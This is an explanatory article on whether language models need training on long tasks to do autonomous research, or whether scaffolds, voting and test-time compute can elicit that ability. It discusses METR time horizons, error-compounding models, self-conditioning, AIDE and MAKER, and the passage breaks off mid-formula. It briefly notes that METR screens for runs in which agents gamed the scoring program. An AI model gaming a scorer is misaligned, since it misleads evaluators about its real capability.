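# Must language models be trained for long autonomous research, or can it be elicited at inference time?

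## The question and how long research tasks are measured

A research agent is a language model that plans research, runs tools or experiments, reads the results and continues without a person directing each step. Such agents now work on some tasks for hours or days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

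Researchers disagree about how language models become able to do long tasks. Some think developers must train them on such tasks. Others think models trained on shorter tasks largely have the ability already, and that better surrounding software and more computation at run time can elicit it. A third group thinks neither approach is yet enough for open-ended research, which has no quick test for whether a result is good.

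### One project from idea to written result

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, asked researchers to speed up a fine-tuning script, a small but typical machine-learning project. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a limited set of examples.) In the trial, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time and help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. The participants steered the work, whereas a research agent would have to do all of it alone.

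Long Yue (2026) reports in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report, that OpenAI sorts its own agents' work using the research group Epoch AI's six categories of AI research activity: deciding what to do, designing the study, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing the results, and communicating the findings.

On the fine-tuning project, an agent might begin by timing each part of the script. It finds that the processors waste much of every step on padding, the blank filler that makes short examples as long as the longest one. It decides to pack several short examples into each row and plans to compare the old and new scripts on the same data, requiring that the finished model's error not rise. Then it writes the code and starts the runs. The new script is much faster, but the error is higher. The agent reads the logs and finds the cause, which is that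 the model is reading across the boundaries between neighbouring examples. It fixes this, repeats the runs and writes a short report with a table of timings.

The correction in the middle makes sense only in light of the failed run before it. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps like these, so nobody can split it into short, independent pieces. As METR points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a long-horizon task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

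An agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations in one run. On a long project, the trajectory can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces earlier text with a summary so that the agent can continue. If the summary omits the failed packing run, the agent may repeat it.

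According to Long, agents at OpenAI did more of all six activities between January and August 2026, but deciding what to do remained a very small part of their output. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### How a model becomes an agent

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has had no specific training in following instructions or using tools. All later training is called post-training, which has two main forms.

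In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example outputs or whole example trajectories. This is called distillation when a stronger model produced the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier is anything that can tell good results from bad, such as a test, a metric, a proof checker or a judging model. Epoch AI observes that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The fine-tuning project also has a good verifier, a clock plus an error measurement, but there is no comparable way to measure whether the project was worth doing.

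A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory, prompts and a control loop. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to the model and starts the next round. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, for example for longer reasoning, search or repeated attempts. The benefit of repeated attempts is usually reported as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A high pass@k is of little practical use without a verifier to identify a successful attempt.

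Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompts, scaffolds, test-time compute or light fine-tuning. Training and inference can overlap. For example, test-time training updates a model's weights while it works on a task.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about long research often run three questions together.

One question is whether a model needs any training as an agent. The direct test is to put a base model in a good scaffold and see how far it gets.

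Another question is whether the training tasks must be long. A model could learn to check its output and recover from errors on ten-minute tasks, then apply those habits to tasks that take days. A laboratory could test this by training two copies of a model with equal compute, one on short tasks and one on long tasks, and comparing them on tasks longer than any in either copy's training.

The last question is whether a given model already has the ability but does not use it. To test this, the experimenter keeps the weights fixed and varies the prompts, the scaffold or the compute.

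Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If a new scaffold doubles the length of task that a current model can finish, the model evidently had unused ability. But if its developer had already trained it extensively as an agent with reinforcement learning, the result doesn't show how a model without that training would have performed. Similarly, a training run on long tasks that improves performance may have created a skill or made an existing one more dependable. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a copy without that training, under the best elicitation available.

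The answer matters because developers and governments rely on tests they run before a model's release. If inference-time methods suffice, a model's measured ability can rise after release without retraining, as users build better scaffolds and use more compute.

### METR's time horizon

All three questions require a measure of how long a task is. The most widely used one comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that individual benchmarks reach their ceiling too quickly to compare models as different in ability as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7, and proposes human working time as a common scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it is expected to complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

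METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and its human time is the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task's human time is four hours.

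METR then connects each model to a scaffold to make an agent, adjusts the agent on a small development set, and runs it six separate times on every task, with limits on time and the amount of text. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. If t is a task's human time and h the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

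p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is a logistic curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b), so a larger b means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, three doublings shorter. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so b = 1.39 / 3, or about 0.46. A 48-hour task is two doublings above the 50% horizon, so the formula gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.92)), or about 28%. The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. The agent has a fair chance at 48-hour tasks but still fails one in five 1.5-hour tasks.

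The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task may take an agent a couple of hours. An agent can also run for three days on something a person would finish in an afternoon. The people METR times start each task without prior context. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster.

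A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This affects how much test-time compute can help. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. With GPT-5's split, six attempts and a perfect verifier would solve only about two-thirds of the tasks.

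### Current horizons

METR's original data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The newer suite gave a faster recent pace. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days, against 165 on the old suite. The estimates for individual models moved as well:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite (170 tasks) | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
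|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

By May 2026 the best models had outgrown this suite too, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a successor on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement, on which models did worse (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take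 a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold each year. An earlier forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, had included a scenario in which growth slowed back to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but there is no sign of that slowdown in the November figure.

A model's time horizon depends on the conditions it works under. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the same model without letting it write out its reasoning first, and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differed from METR's and the model scored close to the maximum on them, so the gap between 40 minutes and a work week does not cleanly measure how much written reasoning and tools contribute.

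### Doubts about the measure

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. In the November suite, most human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a bias that grew with task length could still distort it, for example if stronger professionals took the harder tasks.

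The choice of tasks has a similar effect. In the table above, the change of suite cuts the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by more than half and raises GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Analysis choices also matter more when models can solve most of the tasks in a suite. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

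The most thorough statistical criticism is of METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all twelve of their scores. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An experiment that lifts a small model from 3 minutes to 30 has achieved less than the ratio suggests. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the straight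 line may not hold beyond about 30 hours, where the available tasks ran out.

The logistic form is used for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI performance on a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles, tried another form, in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, as it would if every extra hour carried the same risk of a fatal error. The two forms ranked the models similarly, but their predictions can differ greatly far from the 50% point. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, exponential decay predicts about 6% success on 48-hour tasks, while the logistic curve predicts 28%.

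The 80% horizon needs careful interpretation. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains that the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its ends cannot move separately. If an agent begins to solve a few very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can drop even though the agent does no worse on short tasks. Extrapolating to future horizons is even riskier. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four reasonable models that fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data equally well but give very different forecasts.

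Nathan Witkin, a critic of the chart, argued in Transformer that leading laboratories fine-tune aggressively for benchmarks of this type. If so, part of the rise in horizons reflects training on similar tasks and may not carry over to other work. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real jobs. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and also when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

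Company data show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined the work that its researchers delegate to agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed on 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from a general index of model capability, so the ratios reflect the error in that conversion and the known weakness of 80% horizons, as well as the gap between clean and messy tasks.

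## The case that long research must be trained for

OpenAI released deep research, one of the first research agents for the general public, in February 2025. It searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview recorded three weeks after the launch, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, product leads Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin credited much of its performance to how OpenAI had trained it.

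Before returning to OpenAI, Tobin worked at a startup that built agents in what was then the usual way. A programmer laid out a graph of operations, and a language model made the decisions at some of its nodes. This produced prototypes quickly, but the agents soon failed in real use. The programmers could not foresee every situation, and the models often decided badly because nobody had trained them to make those decisions.

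To build deep research, OpenAI gave a version of its o3 reasoning model a browser and a Python tool, and trained it with reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks. In this end-to-end training, the developers reward the final result and leave the model to find the steps. Fulford argued that no hand-written program could be as flexible, because the agent has to change its plan in response to what it reads. Tobin summarized the case for training as "you get what you optimize for". Fulford would still use a hand-built workflow for predictable work, and Tobin would still put strict rules, such as keeping an agent out of a database, into ordinary code.

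Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, took a stronger position in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview, saying that "the ideal harness is no harness". Before reasoning models existed, developers built elaborate harnesses that called GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning. Reasoning models then answered the same questions without these harnesses, and adding them in many ways made the results worse. Brown expects more capable models to replace today's harnesses too, but accepts that they help for now, since o3 did not get very far in the video game Pokémon without one.

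Prime Intellect, a company that works on reinforcement learning environments, similarly expects future models to learn to manage their own long contexts, according to Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. For example, a model might keep material in a Python session and call other models as needed. Hand-designed compaction would then be unnecessary.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expressed an earlier form of these views in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and an approach that uses more computation overtakes it. A hand-built research workflow also builds in human knowledge, in this case about how to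 do research.

But Sutton named two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, and an agent can search at inference time. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and used little learning. The bitter lesson is therefore an argument against elaborate workflows, but it doesn't settle how to divide computation between training and inference.

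Fulford and Tobin also did not compare training on short tasks with training on long ones. Their experience, with runs that lasted minutes, supports training a model as an agent. The argument that the training tasks must be long rests mainly on what happens to errors over many steps.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the number of steps at which the agent has an even chance of success:

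n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps for a 50% chance | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in the per-step error rate makes the achievable task about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, for example, cuts errors tenfold but adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score.

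The same arithmetic gives a reason to train on long tasks. On a ten-step task, the 99% agent succeeds 90% of the time and the 99.9% agent 99% of the time, so they earn similar rewards. On a 300-step task, they succeed 5% and 74% of the time. Training only on short tasks therefore gives an agent little incentive to reduce its per-step error rate below 1%.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step, independent of one another and impossible to repair. Research agents do repair errors, as in the packing example, and repairing them can matter as much as avoiding them. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but fixes 90% of those errors has the same 693-step horizon as one that errs on 0.1% and fixes none.

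### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks do not come with a count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in human working time instead, as METR does, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of it. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Radioactive decay follows the same curve, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

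The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one-seventieth. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about one to four. Ord judged that the model's curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this to suggest that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

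Human results fit a constant failure rate less well. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would halve the chance of success every 1.5 hours, leaving 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, but it gets that figure by halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, whereas a constant failure rate implies squaring it.

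Later analysis changed Ord's mind about AI agents as well. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted a model with a second adjustable number, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the early part is less likely to fail later. Every AI model in the data had a k below 1, typically around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. The formula gives these success rates:

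| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents do better on very long tasks than simple compounding predicts, and worse on short ones. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than even Ord's new model, and its 99% horizon is about 20 times longer. We cannot yet tell from the data which model is right.

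The value of k has changed little as models have improved. Models now fail less often at every stage, but their success rate still falls faster than people's as tasks get longer. This gives some support to the view that sustained work needs its own training.

However, the failure rate can fall even if no one recovers from errors. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. If an agent fails early on the hard ones, mostly easy ones remain, and the average failure rate drops even if the rate on each task is constant. Ord pointed out in 2025 that pooling people of different ability has the same effect, which could account for part of humans' advantage.

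METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 are also evidence against the idea that errors are independent. If the model failed at random at a uniform rate, there would have been fewer tasks that it always solved or never solved. Many failures therefore come from something the model consistently cannot do on a particular task. Training might supply what is missing, but that could be a piece of knowledge that has nothing to do with the task's length.

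### The effect of a model's own mistakes

METR's tasks differ in too many ways to show whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task simple enough for small models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so only the execution could go wrong.

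The first models tested were open ones from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, but the accuracy on individual turns, p, fell as the task went on instead of staying constant as assumed.

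The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still below its starting level, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, handled the length almost perfectly but still did worse as the share of errors rose.

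Pretraining may explain this. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning and run with thinking mode on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models away from producing likely continuations and towards completing the task correctly. Alternatively, the models may work out each turn independently because the set-up deletes their reasoning from earlier turns.

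Another of their tests makes the second reason plausible. When they cut older turns from the context of a model without reasoning, its performance improved significantly without any training. This remedy suits a running total, where only the latest figure matters, better than research, where an agent may need a result from two days ago. Prompting models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the context and contained new arithmetic errors.

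Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, could do over 100, and GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. A Gemma3 model improved only marginally when it took a majority vote over many short answers, using the same amount of text as reasoning.

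This is good evidence that models with reasoning training can carry out long procedures far more reliably. It doesn't show that the training tasks had to be long, because Sinha and colleagues only tested existing models. They also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from more realistic agent benchmarks, and found something similar in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They warn that such judgements are subjective.

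### Why short examples may not teach recovery

Self-conditioning resembles an older problem called exposure bias. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model predicts each next piece of an existing text, and each prediction starts from the correct text even if the previous prediction was wrong. At run time the model must continue from its own output, errors included, which it has had little practice doing. Sinha and colleagues recount that Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2015. With reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, including their mistakes, and attempts in which it corrects those mistakes get higher scores.

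Published research gives models even less practice in recovering from failures, because it leaves most of them out. A paper on packing short examples would describe the script that worked, but probably not the run with the higher error or the afternoon spent reading logs. A model could learn to imitate thousands of such papers without learning how researchers notice that a result is wrong.

The length of a training task matters because some mistakes take time to show. An agent that doesn't record its settings will usually still get full marks on a ten-minute task, but the same omission can make the final comparison in a three-day project worthless. If the harm appears only that late, only a reward given after it can train the agent out of the habit.

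Such a late reward is hard to learn from because it doesn't show which of a run's many actions deserve credit or blame for the outcome, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains that in pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction after every token (a short piece of text), while in reinforcement learning it gets a single right-or-wrong grade at the end of a whole chain of reasoning. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, whether the run contained 500 tokens or 500,000. When a long run fails because of one bad decision, the sensible decisions around it get the same low score.

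Long tasks also yield few successes to reinforce. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Evaluation is slow too. Brown pointed out in the Latent Space interview that when a model works for three weeks, researchers need at least three weeks to see the result and plan the next experiment. Brown thought this was the strongest argument for expecting slow progress.

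These obstacles help explain why habits suited to long projects might not appear without deliberate training. They also give developers a strong reason to train on shorter tasks and hope the habits carry over.

### Reinforcement learning and the growth of time horizons

The timing of recent progress is another argument for training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its general index of model capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

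In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several growth curves to four measures of capability. On METR's time horizons, Epoch's own index and a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best overall fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning produced the gains, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

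The main objection is that several things changed over the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, and their models began to write out reasoning and used more computation per answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, credited the growth in horizons to better logical reasoning and tool use, and to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks. Better pretraining or scaffolds could have contributed to any of these.

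The dates are uncertain as well. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the change in February or March 2024, about half a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend. Refitting the line with random points left out gave a median date in April 2024, but the plausible range ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. Developers may have used reinforcement learning on code before they released reasoning models, as one commenter suspected of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another commenter suggested cleaner training data as the explanation.

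Ord's 2025 analysis, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Ord assumed was its starting point. Ord estimated how the newer model would score if it wrote no more than the older one, then attributed the improvement at that length to training and the rest to longer output.

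| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The estimates come from one pair of models answering mathematics and science questions rather than carrying out research projects. They also don't show that the older model could have made the same gains by writing more. As Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning taught the newer model to productively use reasoning up to 30 times as long.

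Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes Ord's broader conclusion. A longer task takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. Redwood counts a gain as inference scaling only if the agent's cost rises relative to a person's cost for the same work. It suspects that most of the gains in 2025 came without such a rise. If so, the models themselves had improved, through pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

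Some forecasters who credited reinforcement learning with the growth expected it to slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. Growth has not slowed so far. Reinforcement learning may still have room to grow, or other improvements may be contributing more than those forecasters assumed. Researchers could test reinforcement learning's contribution directly by training copies of one base model with different amounts of it and comparing them at equal inference budgets, but Ord notes that people outside the major laboratories can't easily get the data.

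## The case that it can be elicited at inference time

Supporters of elicitation accept that errors compound over a long run, but they think software around the model can fix this. They argue that current models already do most short tasks well and fail on long ones because they have to manage everything in one growing trajectory. *OneDayAgent* (2026), which describes a harness for everyday tasks, lists three resulting failures: the model takes on too much at once, drifts from the original goal and loses track of what it has done. The harness splits a request into an ordered list of subtasks and gives the model one at a time. It stores the goal and accumulated results outside the model, and passes those results to later subtasks without the full record of how the model got them.

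Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, take the strongest position. They write that "LLMs today have just about all the raw intelligence needed" and offer extreme decomposition as an alternative to building ever more capable models. Unlike test-time training, all the methods below leave the model's weights fixed.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest method is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

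pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds with probability p = 0.05 on each of k = 32 independent attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95³², or about 19%. The chance that at least one succeeds (pass@32) is therefore about 81%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, with one attempt per issue. With 250 attempts per issue, it produced at least one correct solution for 56%, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Across several tasks and models, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude.

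In best-of-k selection, a verifier scores all k attempts and the scaffold submits the highest-scoring one. To speed up the fine-tuning script described earlier, an agent could write 32 versions, time them all, discard those that raise the model's error and keep the fastest of the rest.

### AIDE's search over programs

Unlike independent attempts, a tree search builds on what earlier attempts found. The best-known example in machine learning is AIDE, which Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues designed for problems such as Kaggle's online prediction contests (*AIDE*, 2025). According to *MLE-World* (2026), most later agents for machine-learning engineering build on AIDE.

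An ordinary agent adds every observation to its context and chooses its next action in light of the whole history. Jiang and colleagues instead treat the job as an optimization problem. If S is the set of possible programs and h(s) is the score of program s, the aim is to find

s* = argmax h(s), for s in S

A program's score doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at it, so AIDE can judge each program by itself. One long project becomes a series of short edits, each with its own score. The search works as follows:

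1. The model writes a brief plan and a complete program. AIDE runs the program and records its output and its score on held-out data. It repeats this until it has a set number of drafts, each of which becomes the root of a tree.
2. If some program is faulty and AIDE has not used up the repair attempts allowed on that branch, the model gets the code and the error log and tries to fix it.
3. Otherwise, AIDE normally picks the working program with the best score and asks the model for exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that the effect of the change is measurable.
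4. AIDE runs the new program and adds it to the tree beneath the one it came from.
5. AIDE repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then returns the program with the highest score.

A fixed rule determines what to work on next, and the model only writes and repairs code. Its prompt stays short however long the search lasts, because it contains a brief description of the data and a summary of earlier attempts, with their main ideas, scores and settings. In *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), one complete run consisted of 30 programs.

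Under this rule, AIDE can pass over a script that might need only a small fix, as the packing example shows. Suppose the score is the script's speed, or zero if the model's error rises. The faulty packing script runs without crashing, so unless the model reading the output recognizes a bug, the script scores zero and AIDE improves a different one. A researcher might keep working on the packing script, suspecting that a small fix would make it the fastest.

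*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) concludes from the success of the AIDE scaffold that scaffolding is as important as the underlying model's intelligence. Early results on MLE-bench, OpenAI's set of Kaggle contests, are consistent with this. With GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of contests, while OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, won them in 4.4%. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1-preview roughly doubled AIDE's rate, to 16.9%.

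### Checking each step

Repeating a whole task helps little when the task is very long. An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error, and 32 attempts raise that only to about 0.14%. It is better to catch errors during the run.

Suppose a checker examines every step, catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work, and the agent redoes each rejected step until it passes. Of 1,000 first tries, about ten are wrong, and the checker catches nine of them, so the error rate among accepted steps is about 0.1%. The task length at which the agent has an even chance of success rises from about 69 steps to about 690, as it would after training that cut the error rate tenfold. The agent needs less than 1% more attempts, plus one check per step. A second checker that caught 90% of the remaining errors would raise that length to about 6,900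 steps. If the checker sometimes rejected correct work, the agent would need more retries but would not make more mistakes.

All this assumes that each retry has an independent chance of being right, and that the second checker does not miss the same errors as the first.

### The million-step experiment

When all correct answers to a step are identical, the scaffold can ask the model several times and take a vote instead of using a separate checker. Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models working alone had succeeded reliably only up to five or six discs, which take at most 63 moves.

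The researchers' system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call. No call includes the full history, so the model cannot be led into more mistakes by a record of its earlier ones, as happened in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

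For each move, MAKER keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. (Here k is the size of the lead, not the number of attempts.) If the model gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the correct answer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

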